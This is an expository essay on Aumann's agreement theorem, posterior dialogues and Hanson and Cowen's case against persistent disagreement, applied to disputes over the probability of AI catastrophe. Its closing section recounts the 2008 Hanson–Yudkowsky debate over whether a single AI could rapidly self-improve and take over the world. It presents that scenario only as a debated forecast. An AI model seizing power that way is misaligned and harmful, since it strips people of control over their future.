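# Whether exchanging probabilities alone is enough for agreement: Aumann's theorem, posterior dialogues and disputes about AI risk

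## Two ways to report a belief, and what "enough for agreement" can mean

Aumann's agreement theorem is about Bayesians, idealized reasoners who adjust their probabilities to new information exactly as the rules of probability require. Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, proved that if two Bayesians started with the same probabilities, and their current probabilities for some claim are common knowledge (each knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on without end), then those current probabilities are equal. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that two Bayesians can get to that point by taking turns announcing their current probabilities, with each adjusting to what the other has just said. Neither has to show the other any evidence.

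The result bears on what two people should tell each other when they give different probabilities that AI will cause a catastrophe. They could exchange the probabilities, as the theorem seems to recommend. They could instead say how strong they think their evidence is, or share the evidence itself.

Public estimates of the probability of AI "doom" vary widely. Scribner's Axios article *Here's how AI could kill us all* (September 2026) collects several. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has put the chance at 99.99%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10% to 25%, and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has said 10% to 20%. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, regards any figure as a wild guess but thinks the catastrophe is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Some of this spread arises because people define "doom" differently. Some mean only human extinction, while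 others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control. Aumann's theorem doesn't help two people who are estimating the chances of different events, so we will assume from here on that both are estimating the chance of the same event.

### What a probability leaves out

A person's prior is the probability she gives a claim before taking some piece of evidence into account, and her posterior is the probability she gives it afterwards. Both are relative to that evidence, so her posterior after this morning's reading is her prior for this afternoon's.

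Bayes's rule connects the two, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so that 10% becomes 1:9 and 50% becomes 1:1. The rule then takes one line:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In symbols, with H for the claim and E for the evidence:

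P(H|E) / P(not-H|E) = [P(H) / P(not-H)] × [P(E|H) / P(E|not-H)]

This follows from the more familiar form of the rule, P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E). Dividing this formula by the same formula for not-H cancels P(E).

Suppose Ann's prior probability of an AI catastrophe is 10%. She then reads about a safety test and judges its result to be three times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Her odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, or 1:3, so her posterior probability is 25%.

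Ann can now report her belief in two short ways. She can announce "25%", which is a bare posterior, or she can say that her evidence favors catastrophe by three to one, which is a likelihood ratio. A listener who hears only "25%" cannot tell how she got there. She might have started at 10% and seen that evidence, which gives the listener a reason to move up. She might have started at 25% and seen nothing relevant, which gives the listener no reason to move. Or she might have started at 50% and seen evidence three times as probable if no catastrophe is coming, which gives the listener a reason to move down. A listener who hears only the likelihood ratio learns how the test changed Ann's opinion but not how worried she is, which someone would want to know to predict how she will vote or where she will work.

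If the listener knows that Ann started at 10%, both reports give him the same information. He can divide her posterior odds of 1:3 by her prior odds of 1:9 to recover the likelihood ratio of 3. This is why the theorem needs a common prior, the assumption that all parties would hold the same probabilities if they had the same information. If people share a prior and know that they do, a posterior alone can convey everything a likelihood ratio does.

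The same arithmetic shows how strong the assumption of a common prior is in the case of AI. A probability of 99.99% is odds of 9,999:1, and 10% is odds of 1:9. If two people with those views started from the same prior, the likelihood ratios of their evidence must differ by a factor of about 90,000. That would take ten or eleven unrelated findings as strong as Ann's safety test, all known to only one of them. This is hard to believe of people who read much the same papers. More likely, they started with different priors, they judge the same findings differently, or they never calculated their figures. Hinton, quoted by Scribner, called such estimates wild guesses based on a gut feeling.

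### Knowing, and knowing that others know

The theorem's other demanding condition is common knowledge, which is much stronger than two people each knowing what the other thinks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor, Peter, will be late. Philosophers call this mutual knowledge, and each student may still suppose that she alone knows. Then one student says out loud that Peter has told her he will be late again. Nobody learns anything new about Peter's arrival, but the students now have common knowledge that he will be late, because each knows that the others know, knows that they know that she knows, and so on.

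Theorists model what a person knows as an information partition, which divides the possible states of the world into groups whose members she cannot tell apart. Ian Ball, lecturing on game theory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2025, illustrated this with the roll of a die. One player, here called Ann, learns only whether the roll is in the group 1–2, 3–4 or 5–6, while the other, Ben, learns only whether it is odd or even.

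Suppose the die lands on 3, and consider the claim that it did not land on 6. Ann knows the roll is a 3 or a 4, and Ben knows it is odd, so both know the claim is true. But Ann does not know that Ben knows, because she cannot rule out a 4, and on a 4 Ben would have learned "even" and could not have ruled out a 6. Ball's students checked the other rolls and found none on which Ann knows that both of them know.

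In *Common Knowledge and Aumann’s Agreement Theorem*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2015) describes a mechanical way to find out what is common knowledge, by zigzagging between the partitions. The method starts with the actual roll, 3, and adds whatever Ann cannot tell apart from it, which is 4. It then adds whatever Ben cannot tell apart from 3 or 4, which is the other odd numbers and the other even numbers. All six faces are now included, so the only thing common knowledge between Ann and Ben is that the die landed on one of them.

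Ben now announces his probability that the roll was not a 6, which would be 100% on an odd roll and two thirds on an even roll. He says "100%". Ann already agreed with that number, but she learns from it that the roll was odd. She knew it was a 3 or a 4, so it must be a 3. It is now common knowledge that the roll was odd, and therefore not a 6. Ann could infer which group Ben was in from a single number because she knew how his information divided up the possibilities. Aaronson argues in *The Complexity of Agreement* (2004) that if the speakers do not know each other's partitions, their messages are useless to them.

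People can also keep learning from a public statement long after it is made. In a well-known puzzle, two children both have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's but not her own. Their teacher announces that at least one of them is muddy, which both can already see, and then asks whether either knows the state of her own forehead. Neither does. But each can now reason that if her own forehead were clean, the other child would have seen that and known at once that she was muddy. Since the other child didn't know, both know they are muddy when the teacher asks again. In Aaronson's version, a hundred children stay seated through ninety-nine requests to stand up and all stand at the hundredth, because they learned something each time nobody stood. A posterior dialogue, in which two people keep announcing their current posteriors, works in much the same way, and even an announcement that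 repeats the last one can give the listener new information.

Aaronson says people can reason reliably through only three or four levels of "I know that you know". His example is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the winner is whoever comes closest to two thirds of the average. Perfectly rational players who knew each other to be so would all pick 0, but against ordinary people the number to pick is about 20. The late instructor suggests that this limit matters less than it might, because a remark that everyone hears supplies all the levels at once. But people may still change their minds after hearing it. The economist Robin Hanson, in *We Can't Foresee to Disagree*, points out that Aumann's condition concerns people's current opinions, and asks how often a conversation ends with everyone sure that nobody has changed their mind since last speaking.

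### Four claims in one

The statement that exchanging posteriors is "enough for agreement" covers four separate claims, and someone can accept one and reject the next.

The weakest meaning is that the parties end up with the same number. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that exchanging probabilities achieves this for Bayesians with a common prior and finite information partitions. Reaching the same number is not much of an achievement by itself. As Aaronson remarks, two people who ignored all their evidence and said "50%" would agree before exchanging any messages.

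A stronger claim is that the number they agree on is the pooled posterior, the probability they would hold if they combined all their evidence. Suppose that Ann and Ben share a prior of 10% for an AI catastrophe, and that each has moved to 25% after seeing a finding with a likelihood ratio of 3. They already agree. But if the findings are conditionally independent, meaning that, given whether the catastrophe will happen, one finding doesn't change the probability of the other, then the likelihood ratios multiply. The prior odds of 1:9 become 9:9, and the pooled posterior is 50%. If Ann and Ben had read about the same test, it would still be 25%. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that ideal reasoners who exchange only posteriors can settle on a different number from the one they would reach by sharing their evidence directly, but that such cases are rare in a precise mathematical sense.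 For anyone who has to act on the answer, reaching the pooled posterior matters more than merely agreeing, because two people can agree on 25% when their combined evidence supports 50%.

Neither of these claims limits how long the dialogue takes. A dialogue that provably ends could still outlast a human lifetime. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed how to construct, for any number of steps, a case in which two people repeat the same conflicting posteriors until the last step and only then agree. So the claim that people will agree within a conversation of feasible length is a further one. Aaronson began his 2004 paper expecting the length of the conversation to explain why honest, rational people keep disagreeing in real life, but concluded that it mostly doesn't.

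The last claim is that real people can reach agreement by exchanging probabilities. A reader of Aaronson's 2026 post *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem* asked whether two people who had studied his paper could simply follow the procedure and agree about tomorrow's rain, or even about runaway growth in AI capabilities. Aaronson replied that they could certainly try. Success is guaranteed if they share a prior, are perfectly honest and rational, know all this about each other, and know that they know it, and he left the reader to judge how often that happens. A reviewer on LessWrong, in a post that takes its title from *We Can't Disagree Forever*, describes what following the procedure tends to feel like. You hear that the other person's probability is now 70%, try to work out what she must have seen to arrive at it, and can't. Whether people do any better on AI has to be tested by experiment,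 and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* covers one attempt, with 22 forecasters and experts who disagreed.

### Three pieces of advice

People who disagree can get three kinds of advice, and the advisers differ on which of these four claims are true and which matter.

One way to report beliefs is to exchange posteriors. Its best-known defenders, Hanson and his fellow economist Tyler Cowen, hold that a person's opinion is a powerful summary of everything she knows (quoted in Econlib, 2015).

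Another way to report a belief is to share likelihood ratios, as the Overcoming Bias blog post *Share likelihood ratios, not posterior beliefs* recommends. The post grants that a perfect Bayesian who knew the priors could work back from two posteriors to the evidence behind them, but warns that people in a hurry will tend to average the two numbers.

The remaining advice is to exchange the evidence itself and not worry about the probabilities. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues for this in *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk*, a reply to a blogger who had called two pessimistic authors overconfident. Harms objects that the blogger knows almost nothing about the experiences and priors that led the two authors to their posteriors, so the discussion should be about their ideas. According to *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”*, Eliezer Yudkowsky,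 one of the two authors, would rather people stopped trading probabilities of doom and asked each other for the smallest policy they think would be enough to prevent extinction.

The essay *Frequentist Statistics are Frequently Subjective* recommends that scientists publish both likelihood ratios for the popular hypotheses and, above all, the raw data, so that readers can compute the ratios themselves.

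## Why honest Bayesians who announce posteriors end up agreeing

The advice to exchange posteriors rests on a proof of about six lines. Aumann published it with "some diffidence" because he thought it mathematically trivial once the definitions were in place. But Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) recall in *Rational Dialogues* that when they came across the paper in 1977, neither they nor their adviser, the economist Kenneth Arrow, could believe it or work it out.

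### The theorem and its proof

Aumann starts with a set of possible states of the world, a prior probability P over those states that both people share, and an information partition for each person. The groups in a partition are its cells, and every cell has some prior probability above zero. A person's posterior for a claim H is then the share of her cell's probability that falls on states where H is true:

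posterior for H in cell C = P(H and C) / P(C)

As in the die example, a fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state that the zigzag between the two partitions can reach from the actual state. Aumann shows that each turn of the zigzag adds one more "knows that". Ann knows a fact if it holds in every state in her cell, she knows that Ben knows it if it holds everywhere in each of Ben's cells that overlaps hers, and so on.

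Aumann's theorem is that if Ann and Ben have the same prior, and at the actual state it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior for H is q₁ and Ben's is q₂, then q₁ = q₂.

To prove it, let M be the set of all states that the zigzag reaches.

1. M consists of whole cells of Ann's partition, because a zigzag that reaches one state in a cell of hers takes in the rest of that cell. Call these cells C₁, C₂ and so on up to Cₖ.
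2. It is common knowledge that Ann's posterior is q₁, so she would hold q₁ in every one of these cells. For each cell, P(H and Cⱼ) / P(Cⱼ) = q₁.
3. Multiplying both sides by P(Cⱼ) gives P(H and Cⱼ) = q₁ × P(Cⱼ).
4. The cells do not overlap, and together they fill M. Adding up the equations for all of them gives P(H and M) = q₁ × P(M).
5. M also consists of whole cells of Ben's partition, so the same steps give P(H and M) = q₂ × P(M).
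6. Both q₁ and q₂ therefore equal P(H and M) / P(M), and so they equal each other.

The same reasoning applies to a school where every pupil belongs to exactly one class and one club. The classes correspond to Ann's cells, the clubs to Ben's, and the whole school to M. If 40% of the pupils in each class are left-handed, then 40% of the school is left-handed. The clubs can't all be 50% left-handed, because then half the school would be.

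Line 2 depends on common knowledge, because without it Ann's posterior might differ from one cell of M to the next. Line 5 depends on the common prior, because without it Ben would be adding up different probabilities from Ann's. No line requires Ann or Ben to know what the other has seen.

### Knowing each other's numbers is not enough

Aumann gives an example of two people who know each other's posteriors and still differ. The four possible states, a, b, c and d, are equally likely. Ann can tell {a, b} from {c, d}, and Ben can tell {a, b, c} from {d}. Both assess the claim that the state is a or d, and the true state is a.

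Ann knows that the state is a or b. The claim is true in one of those two states, so her posterior is 1/2. Ben knows that the state is a, b or c, and the claim is true in one of those three, so his posterior is 1/3.

Each can work out the other's posterior without hearing it. Ann knows that Ben is in the cell {a, b, c} whether the state is a or b, so she knows his posterior is 1/3. Ben doesn't know whether Ann is in {a, b} or {c, d}, but the claim is true in one of the two states in each cell, so he knows her posterior is 1/2.

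But Ben doesn't know that Ann knows his posterior. He can't rule out c, and in c Ann couldn't rule out d, where Ben would be certain that the claim was true. So for all Ben knows, Ann is unsure whether his posterior is 1/3 or 1. The zigzag from a reaches all four states, and Ben's posterior isn't the same in all of them, so it is not common knowledge and the theorem does not apply.

Now let them talk, with Ann going first. This is what they would say in each state if both were truthful and took account of everything said so far:

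| Actual state | Ann | Ben | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| c | 1/2 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Since the state is a, the conversation follows the top row. Ann's opening "1/2" rules out nothing, because she would say it in any state. Ben's "1/3" rules out d, where he would have said "1". Ann already knew that the state wasn't d, so she doesn't change her mind, but it is now common knowledge that d is out. She says "1/2" again, and Ben can now rule out c, because in c she would have known that the state was c or d, heard Ben rule out d, and said "0". He is left with a and b, like Ann, and he says "1/2".

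Ann never changed her probability. Ben learned nothing the first time she announced it, but the second time he learned enough to adopt it. If they had averaged their probabilities instead, both would have ended at 5/12, which is not the right posterior for any information either of them could have had.

The table also has identical rows for a and b, since neither person can tell those states apart. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022), a set of lecture notes for graduate students, uses the same example with b as the actual state. The claim is then false, but Ann and Ben still settle on 1/2. They have used all their evidence correctly, but it isn't enough to distinguish b from a.

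### Why the dialogue has to end

When the partitions are finite, as Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis assumed in 1982, a posterior dialogue has to end because of the way the listener updates. Their later paper, *Rational Dialogues*, sets out the rule. When Ann announces a number, Ben asks in which states she would have announced it, and discards the rest:

Ben's new cell = the states in his old cell where Ann would have announced that number

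Then Ben announces his posterior, and Ann does the same with her cell. The rule applies to every state that could have occurred, so an announcement can split many of the listener's cells at once. In the example, Ben's "1/3" would have split {c, d} if that had been Ann's cell.

Announcements can split cells but never merge them. Ann's announcements can split Ben's cells only along the boundaries between her own, and both began with finitely many cells, so the splitting eventually stops. From then on, Ann would announce the same number in every state that Ben considers possible, and the same is true with their roles reversed. Each person's number is therefore constant across all the cells in the zigzag, which makes both posteriors common knowledge. By Aumann's theorem, they are equal.

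If Ann's partition has n₁ cells and Ben's has n₂, they agree in fewer than n₁ + n₂ steps, according to Liang. Each informative announcement rules out at least one of the speaker's cells. The speaker's actual cell is never ruled out, so Ann can make at most n₁ − 1 informative announcements and Ben at most n₂ − 1, for a total of n₁ + n₂ − 2. The first announcement may be uninformative without ending the dialogue, as Ann's "1/2" was, because Ben has yet to speak. Any later uninformative announcement ends it. The dialogue therefore takes at most n₁ + n₂ − 1 announcements. In the four-state example, Ann and Ben needed all three that this bound allows, not counting Ben's closing "1/2", which only reports that they agree.

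The bound is less comforting for people who know a lot. Suppose Ann and Ben have each learned the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions. Each of them could have been in any of 2²⁰ cells, about a million, so the bound is about two million announcements. (For approximate agreement, Aaronson later found a limit that does not depend on how much the speakers know.)

The conclusion also holds when some of the idealizations are relaxed. The 1982 proof needs finite partitions, but Lars Tyge Nielsen extended the result to infinitely many states in 1984. *Delta-Epsilon-Common Knowledge and Quantitative Agreement Theorems* (2026) proves that people who only approximately learn each other's posteriors end up with approximately equal posteriors. This is consistent with Aumann's example, in which Ann and Ben know each other's posteriors exactly and still differ. The theorem averages over all the states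 that could have occurred, and Ann would not have known Ben's posterior in c or d.

Another difficulty is that common knowledge in the strict sense may never arise if nobody can be quite sure when a message arrives. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023) defines common knowledge differently, so that such messages can produce it, and under this definition the speakers' posteriors still become equal.

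### Standoffs that end suddenly

Two people can make progress for a long time without either changing their probability. Liang gives a small example with nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. Bob can tell {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} apart. Carly can tell {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} apart. The actual state is 1. In each round, they simultaneously announce their probabilities that the state is 3 or 4.

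In the first round Bob says 1/3 and Carly says 1/2. Neither learns anything about the state. Carly already knew that Bob was in {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, and he would have said 1/3 either way. Bob already knew that Carly was in {1, 2, 3, 4}. So they repeat the same probabilities in the second round. But if Bob had been in {4, 5, 6}, Carly's 1/2 would have told him that the state was 4, and he would now have said 1. Since he said 1/3 again, Carly can rule out 4, and in the third round she also says 1/3.

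Such a standoff can last for any number of rounds, as Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved, and an example in *Rational Dialogues* shows how. Rescaled to whole numbers, it amounts to drawing one ticket at random from a box of 3,280. Each ticket says "yes" or "no" and also has a row and a column number. Ann sees only the row and Ben sees only the column, and the claim is that the ticket says "yes". Both know how many tickets of each kind are in the box:

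| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 27 yes, 9 no | | | | |
| Row 2 | | 27 yes | 9 no | | |
| Row 3 | 72 no | 216 yes | | | |
| Row 4 | | | 3 yes | | 1 no |
| Row 5 | | 729 no | | 2,187 yes | |

Suppose the ticket comes from row 1, column 1. The conversation goes like this:

1. Ann says 3/4. Three quarters of the tickets in every row say "yes", so this tells Ben nothing.
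2. Ben says 1/4. Column 4 is all "yes" and column 5 is all "no", so he would have said 1 or 0 there. Both columns are out.
3. Ann says 3/4. With columns 4 and 5 gone, row 4 has only "yes" tickets left and row 5 has only "no" tickets, so those rows are out.
4. Ben says 1/4. Column 2 now has only "yes" tickets and column 3 only "no" tickets, so those columns are out.
5. Ann says 3/4. Row 2 is now empty, and row 3 has only "no" tickets left, so row 3 is out.
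6. Ben is left with the 36 tickets in row 1, column 1. He says 3/4.

Every announcement after Ann's first ruled something out, and Ben changed his number as soon as he had a reason to, but a listener would have heard two stubborn people repeat themselves until one abruptly gave in. Adding rows and columns in the same pattern makes the repetition last longer. *Rational Dialogues* proves that almost any finite exchange of numbers could have come from two rational people.

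This standoff depends on the coincidence that all five rows give Ann exactly the same posterior. If the counts were slightly different, so that each row gave a different posterior, her first announcement would reveal her row. Ben would then know both the row and the column, and they would agree as soon as he replied. So the example shows that ideal reasoners can have a long standoff, but it gives no reason to expect one.

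### Working out what the other person saw

In the examples so far, each person knows exactly what the other could have observed. Aumann closes his paper with a case in which they know less. Ann and Ben are estimating the chance that a coin will land heads on its next toss. They start by considering every possible bias of the coin equally likely. Under that prior, someone who has seen h heads in n tosses should assign a probability of (h + 1) / (n + 2) to heads on the next toss.

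Suppose each of them has tossed the coin once and both know this. Ann got heads, so her posterior is 2/3, and Ben got tails, so his is 1/3. When they exchange these numbers, each can infer the other's toss. They now both know of one head and one tail, and both move to 1/2.

Now suppose neither knows how many tosses the other has had. Ann has seen HHHT and Ben has seen HTTT. Their posteriors are again 2/3 and 1/3, from (3 + 1) / (4 + 2) and (1 + 1) / (4 + 2). But Ben can't tell how many tosses Ann's 2/3 is based on, since one head in one toss or five heads in seven would give the same number. Aumann remarks that each may be inclined to give more weight to their own tosses, and that both should revise their numbers, though it isn't clear that one exchange would make them equal.

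Aumann doesn't calculate what happens next, which depends on how many tosses each expects the other to have had. Suppose both know that each of them had either one toss or four, with equal probability and independently of the other. Ann hears Ben's 1/3. If he tossed once, he must have got tails, which she gives probability 1/3 based on her own tosses. If he tossed four times, he must have got exactly one head, which she gives probability 8/63. So she puts the odds at 21:8 that he tossed only once.

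If Ben tossed once, he and Ann have three heads and two tails between them, and the right probability is 4/7. If he tossed four times, they have four heads and four tails, and it is 1/2. Weighting these probabilities by 21 and 8 gives Ann a new posterior of 16/29, or about 55%. The same reasoning gives Ben 13/29, or about 45%.

Ann and Ben are closer but don't agree yet, so they announce their new probabilities. If Ann had tossed only once, she would now be at 48%. Ben can therefore infer from her 55% that she tossed four times, and she can infer the same about him from his 45%. Each now knows of four heads and four tails, so both say 50%.

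Since 50% is also the average of 2/3 and 1/3, it may look as if they could have met in the middle at the start. But suppose Ben had in fact tossed once and got tails. The opening numbers would be exactly the same, and the conversation would end somewhere else:

| Ben's tosses | Speaker | Opening number | After one exchange | After two exchanges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTTT | Ann | 67% | 55% | 50% |
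| HTTT | Ben | 33% | 45% | 50% |
| T | Ann | 67% | 55% | 57% |
| T | Ben | 33% | 52% | 57% |

In the bottom two rows, Ann and Ben are at 55% and 52% after one exchange, and then both go up to 57%, which no compromise between the two could give. Ann infers from Ben's 52% that he had tossed only once, so she had been giving his tails too much weight. Ben infers from her 55% that she had tossed four times.

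Two people who already agree may still have reason to change their probabilities. The LessWrong reviewer of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis imagines a coin that is equally likely to be biased 90% toward heads or 90% toward tails. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one of the two flips, chosen at random, and neither knows which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% sure that the coin favors heads.

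Abigail says so, and Benjamin infers that she saw heads. There is a 50% chance that she saw the same flip as he did, in which case she was bound to see heads. Otherwise she saw the other flip, which lands heads 90% of the time if the coin favors heads and 10% of the time if it favors tails. So her announcement had a probability of 95% if the coin favors heads and 55% if it favors tails. Benjamin multiplies his odds of 9:1 by 95/55 and gets about 15.5:1, or 94%. Abigail can follow his reasoning and joins him there. (They would have done better to say which flip they saw, which would have taken them to 99% or left them at 90%.)

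The reviewer contrasts this with haggling in a market, where one person bids 10%, the other bids 90%, and they work toward a price. People may reach agreement by moving toward each other's numbers without considering what the other might have seen, but the theorems don't support the number they agree on.

### What the listener has to know

To make these inferences, the listener has to know what the speaker would have said in other circumstances. Aumann acknowledges that his proof assumes the information partitions are common knowledge. He argues that this doesn't make the theorem less general, because a full description of a state can include how each person gets her information. Liang shows how this works when Ann is unsure whether Ben has learned some fact. The modeler splits each state in two, one in which he has learned it and one in which he hasn't, and puts both in the same cell of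 Ann's partition. Ann's uncertainty about Ben's partition then becomes uncertainty about which state is the true one.

This makes the partitions less of a problem, but the common prior now has to cover more. In the coin example, Ann and Ben need the same prior about both the coin and how many tosses each of them would get. Aumann assumes they share the prior about the tosses, and he accepts that exchanging posteriors makes sense as a way to exchange information but not to settle "innate" differences in priors.

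Even a shared prior isn't enough for agreement if the speakers don't know that they share it, as *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* argues. Aumann's argument for common priors is that people's probabilities should differ only when their information does. At most, this shows that rational people update from the same prior, not that they know what that prior is.

In the coin example, suppose Ann and Ben both think that each of them had a 90% chance of getting four tosses, but Ben wrongly believes that Ann puts it at 50%. After the first exchange, he expects her to say 55% if she has had four tosses, or 48% if she has had one. She says 52%. Their priors are identical and she has made no mistake, but Ben can't match her number to anything she could have seen.

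## Hanson's argument that lasting disagreement shows a fault

In *Are Disagreements Honest?*, Cowen and Hanson (2004) use Aumann's theorem, which is about ideal reasoners, to criticize real people. They argue that people who knowingly keep disagreeing about a matter of fact usually do so because they break standards of reasoning that they expect others to meet. They call such disagreements dishonest, but do not mean that anybody is lying.

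### An opinion as a summary of what someone knows

In Cowen and Hanson's example, John and Mary hear a noise, look out of nearby windows and see a car speeding away. John thinks it was an old tan Ford, and Mary thinks it was a newer brown Chevy. Mary may have no idea what gave John that impression. But if he is honest, and would believe what she does given the same information, she can infer from his opinion that he noticed something she didn't. She has no reason to give her own glimpse more weight just because it was hers. If she has better eyesight, her glimpse deserves more weight, but then John should give it more weight too. If they can't agree whose eyesight is better, that is another factual question, and they can combine what they know about it, such as who wears glasses.

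The argument still works under weaker assumptions than Aumann's, so showing that real people fall short of his assumptions isn't enough to refute it. Suppose Mary thinks there is a 5% chance that John is being dishonest or that she misheard him. Her estimate is then a weighted average, with 95% of the weight on what she would think if John were honest and she had heard him correctly. If John has similar doubts about her, these doubts can explain a gap of only about five percentage points between their estimates, and a much larger gap would require much larger doubts.

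John and Mary don't need unbiased minds either. Cowen and Hanson compare a biased person to a company with many irrational employees and a rational chief executive, who treats what they tell her as data and corrects for their biases as best she can. Two such companies would not knowingly issue conflicting statements. Mary's mood and habits of analysis will also affect her opinion, which gives her a further reason to listen to John. He formed his opinion in a different frame of mind, and an average over several frames of mind is more reliable than one picked at random.

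The common prior assumption does matter, because Bayesians with different priors can disagree forever. Cowen and Hanson accept that theorists haven't settled which differences in priors are rational, so they ask the easier question of which differences people themselves consider rational. Hanson argues separately that people should reconsider priors they acquired by accident.

Cowen and Hanson base their answer on how people criticize each other. When a judge hears a case in which he has an interest, or a manager assigns himself the important sales presentation, people usually complain that he sincerely believes something flattering without enough reason. Yet most people seem to hold a belief like this, that they are better than others at resisting bias. In surveys that Cowen and Hanson cite, 94% of university professors thought they were better at their jobs than their average colleague,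 and almost half of sociologists expected to become one of the ten leading figures in their field. If John and Mary each start out assuming that they reason better than the other, each has an excuse to discount the other's opinion on any topic.

Cowen and Hanson call someone meta-rational if she seeks only the truth, acts as if she understands these results and doesn't favor herself in this way. Two meta-rational people who recognized each other would stop having disagreements of this kind. If one person in ten thousand were meta-rational, and two billion people each had a hundred long conversations with others picked at random, there would be 100 billion conversations. One in 100 million of them would be between two meta-rational people, so there should be about a thousand pairs who no longer disagree. Cowen and Hanson know of none, apart from some relationships that look like those of cult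 members or fans. They call the calculation crude, but conclude that meta-rational people are either extremely rare or unable to recognize each other.

This part of the case is weaker than the rest. The surveys are good evidence that people flatter themselves, but not that self-flattery keeps a particular disagreement going. Cowen and Hanson allow that two honest people might differ because they were born with different attitudes that have nothing to do with their own abilities. Even where self-flattery is to blame, the argument doesn't show who is flattering himself. John and Mary could both accept everything in the paper and each conclude that the other is at fault.

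### Reasoners who make mistakes

Two honest people might also disagree because one of them has made a mistake in reasoning. Hanson (2003), in *For Bayesian wannabes, are disagreements not about information?*, considers people who want to be Bayesians with a common prior but don't have the computing power. Suppose two of these "wannabes" agree that their estimates meet certain consistency conditions that are easy to check. Hanson proves that they can then knowingly disagree about a fact only if they also disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error.

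Someone's average error is how far off their estimates are, averaged over all possible states of the world, so it is the same whichever state is the true one. If two people with different thermometers tell each other their readings and still disagree about the temperature, they must disagree about how far off one of the thermometers tends to be, which doesn't depend on today's weather. Similarly, two wannabes who knowingly disagree about AI catastrophe can't explain their disagreement entirely by something that one of them has learned about AI and the other hasn't. They must also disagree about how well one of them reasons.

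The result does not show that wannabes will come to agree, or help them find out who is making the mistakes. It also fits awkwardly with the advice to exchange bare posteriors, because two people who differ because of their reasoning could learn more by seeing how the other reasoned, which a bare posterior leaves out. The point about frames of mind still applies, though. Someone who knows she makes mistakes should give some weight to another person's answer to the same problem, even if she can't see how they reached it.

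### Why disagreement should be unpredictable

If John says that the car was six years old and Mary then says three, she can usually predict that his next estimate will be above three. Hanson (2002), in *Disagreement is unpredictable*, proved that if two rational people have a common prior, neither can ever tell the other whether the other's next estimate will be above or below their own.

The proof resembles Aumann's. Averaging Mary's estimate over all the states that the zigzag between their partitions can reach gives the estimate of someone who knew only that the true state was one of them. John's next estimate has the same average, and so does Mary's expectation of it. The gap between Mary's estimate and the one she expects from John next therefore averages zero. If it is common knowledge that this gap is not negative, it must be zero in every one of those states, because any positive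 gap would make the average positive. Mary must then expect John's next estimate to equal her own.

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's result is about how a conversation ends, while Hanson's applies at any point during it, even if John and Mary are learning new things as they talk.

Aaronson gives an example that shows how strange this is. Bob says there is a 5% chance that someone will build useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that the chance is 90%. Aaronson says she should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90% on average, though he might actually say 85% or 95%. In a normal conversation, Bob might go up only to 10%, or to 15% out of respect for a friend.

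Alice's 90% already takes account of Bob's 5%, so she should expect his reply to be 90% on average. He will combine what he has learned from her number with whatever he knows that she still doesn't, so his reply could be above or below 90%. A doctor who thinks a patient has a 90% chance of having flu is in the same position when she orders another test. If she expected the result to lower her estimate on average, she should lower it now. Bob could still stick to 5%, but since he can't go above 100%, his replies can average 90% only if he does so no more than about one time in ten.

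In Aaronson's version, the average has to be 90% only for someone who knows just what Alice and Bob have said, and Alice may know more than that. In Aumann's four-state example, Ann opens with 1/2, and if the state is a or b she knows for certain that Ben will reply 1/3. If she announced that she expected a lower number than her own, Ben would realize that the state was a or b, because in c or d she would expect a higher number on average. He would then say 1/2. Announcing the prediction would make it false, which is why Hanson's theorem is about public predictions.

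Real conversations fail even the public version of the test. According to Cowen and Hanson, people can reliably and openly predict which side of their own opinion the other person's will fall on, both in everyday life and in a laboratory experiment that Hanson ran with William Nelson. But the test concerns averages, so it takes many conversations to show a failure convincingly. It also applies only to replies, so two people who have each given an interviewer their probability of AI doom can't fail it until one of them responds to the other.

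### The debate over rapid AI takeoff

Hanson applied this way of thinking to AI in 2008, during a long debate with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. Yudkowsky thought that a single AI could improve itself from weak and unnoticed to capable of taking over the world, perhaps within weeks. Hanson thought this very unlikely. In *Shared AI Wins* (2008), he argued that AI would need a great deal of accumulated content, and that loners who start from scratch rarely beat groups who share what they have.

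Near the end of the debate, Hanson pointed out that most AI researchers disagreed with Yudkowsky and asked, "If he has such revolutionary clues, why can't he tell us?" This applies the argument about John and Mary to one person. Someone whose opinion is far from everybody else's needs either evidence the others lack or a good reason to think he is the better judge.

Yudkowsky replied the next day that he had worn himself out on a walk, trying to work out why he believed what he did about AI, and that Hanson could hardly have done this for him. He thought the hard part of resolving a disagreement was for each side to uncover the true sources of its own beliefs. He also doubted the experts Hanson relied on, so the two were now arguing about whose judgment was more reliable. His reason was that economists who study growth have only studied human beings, and he was asking what would happen once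 minds were no longer human.

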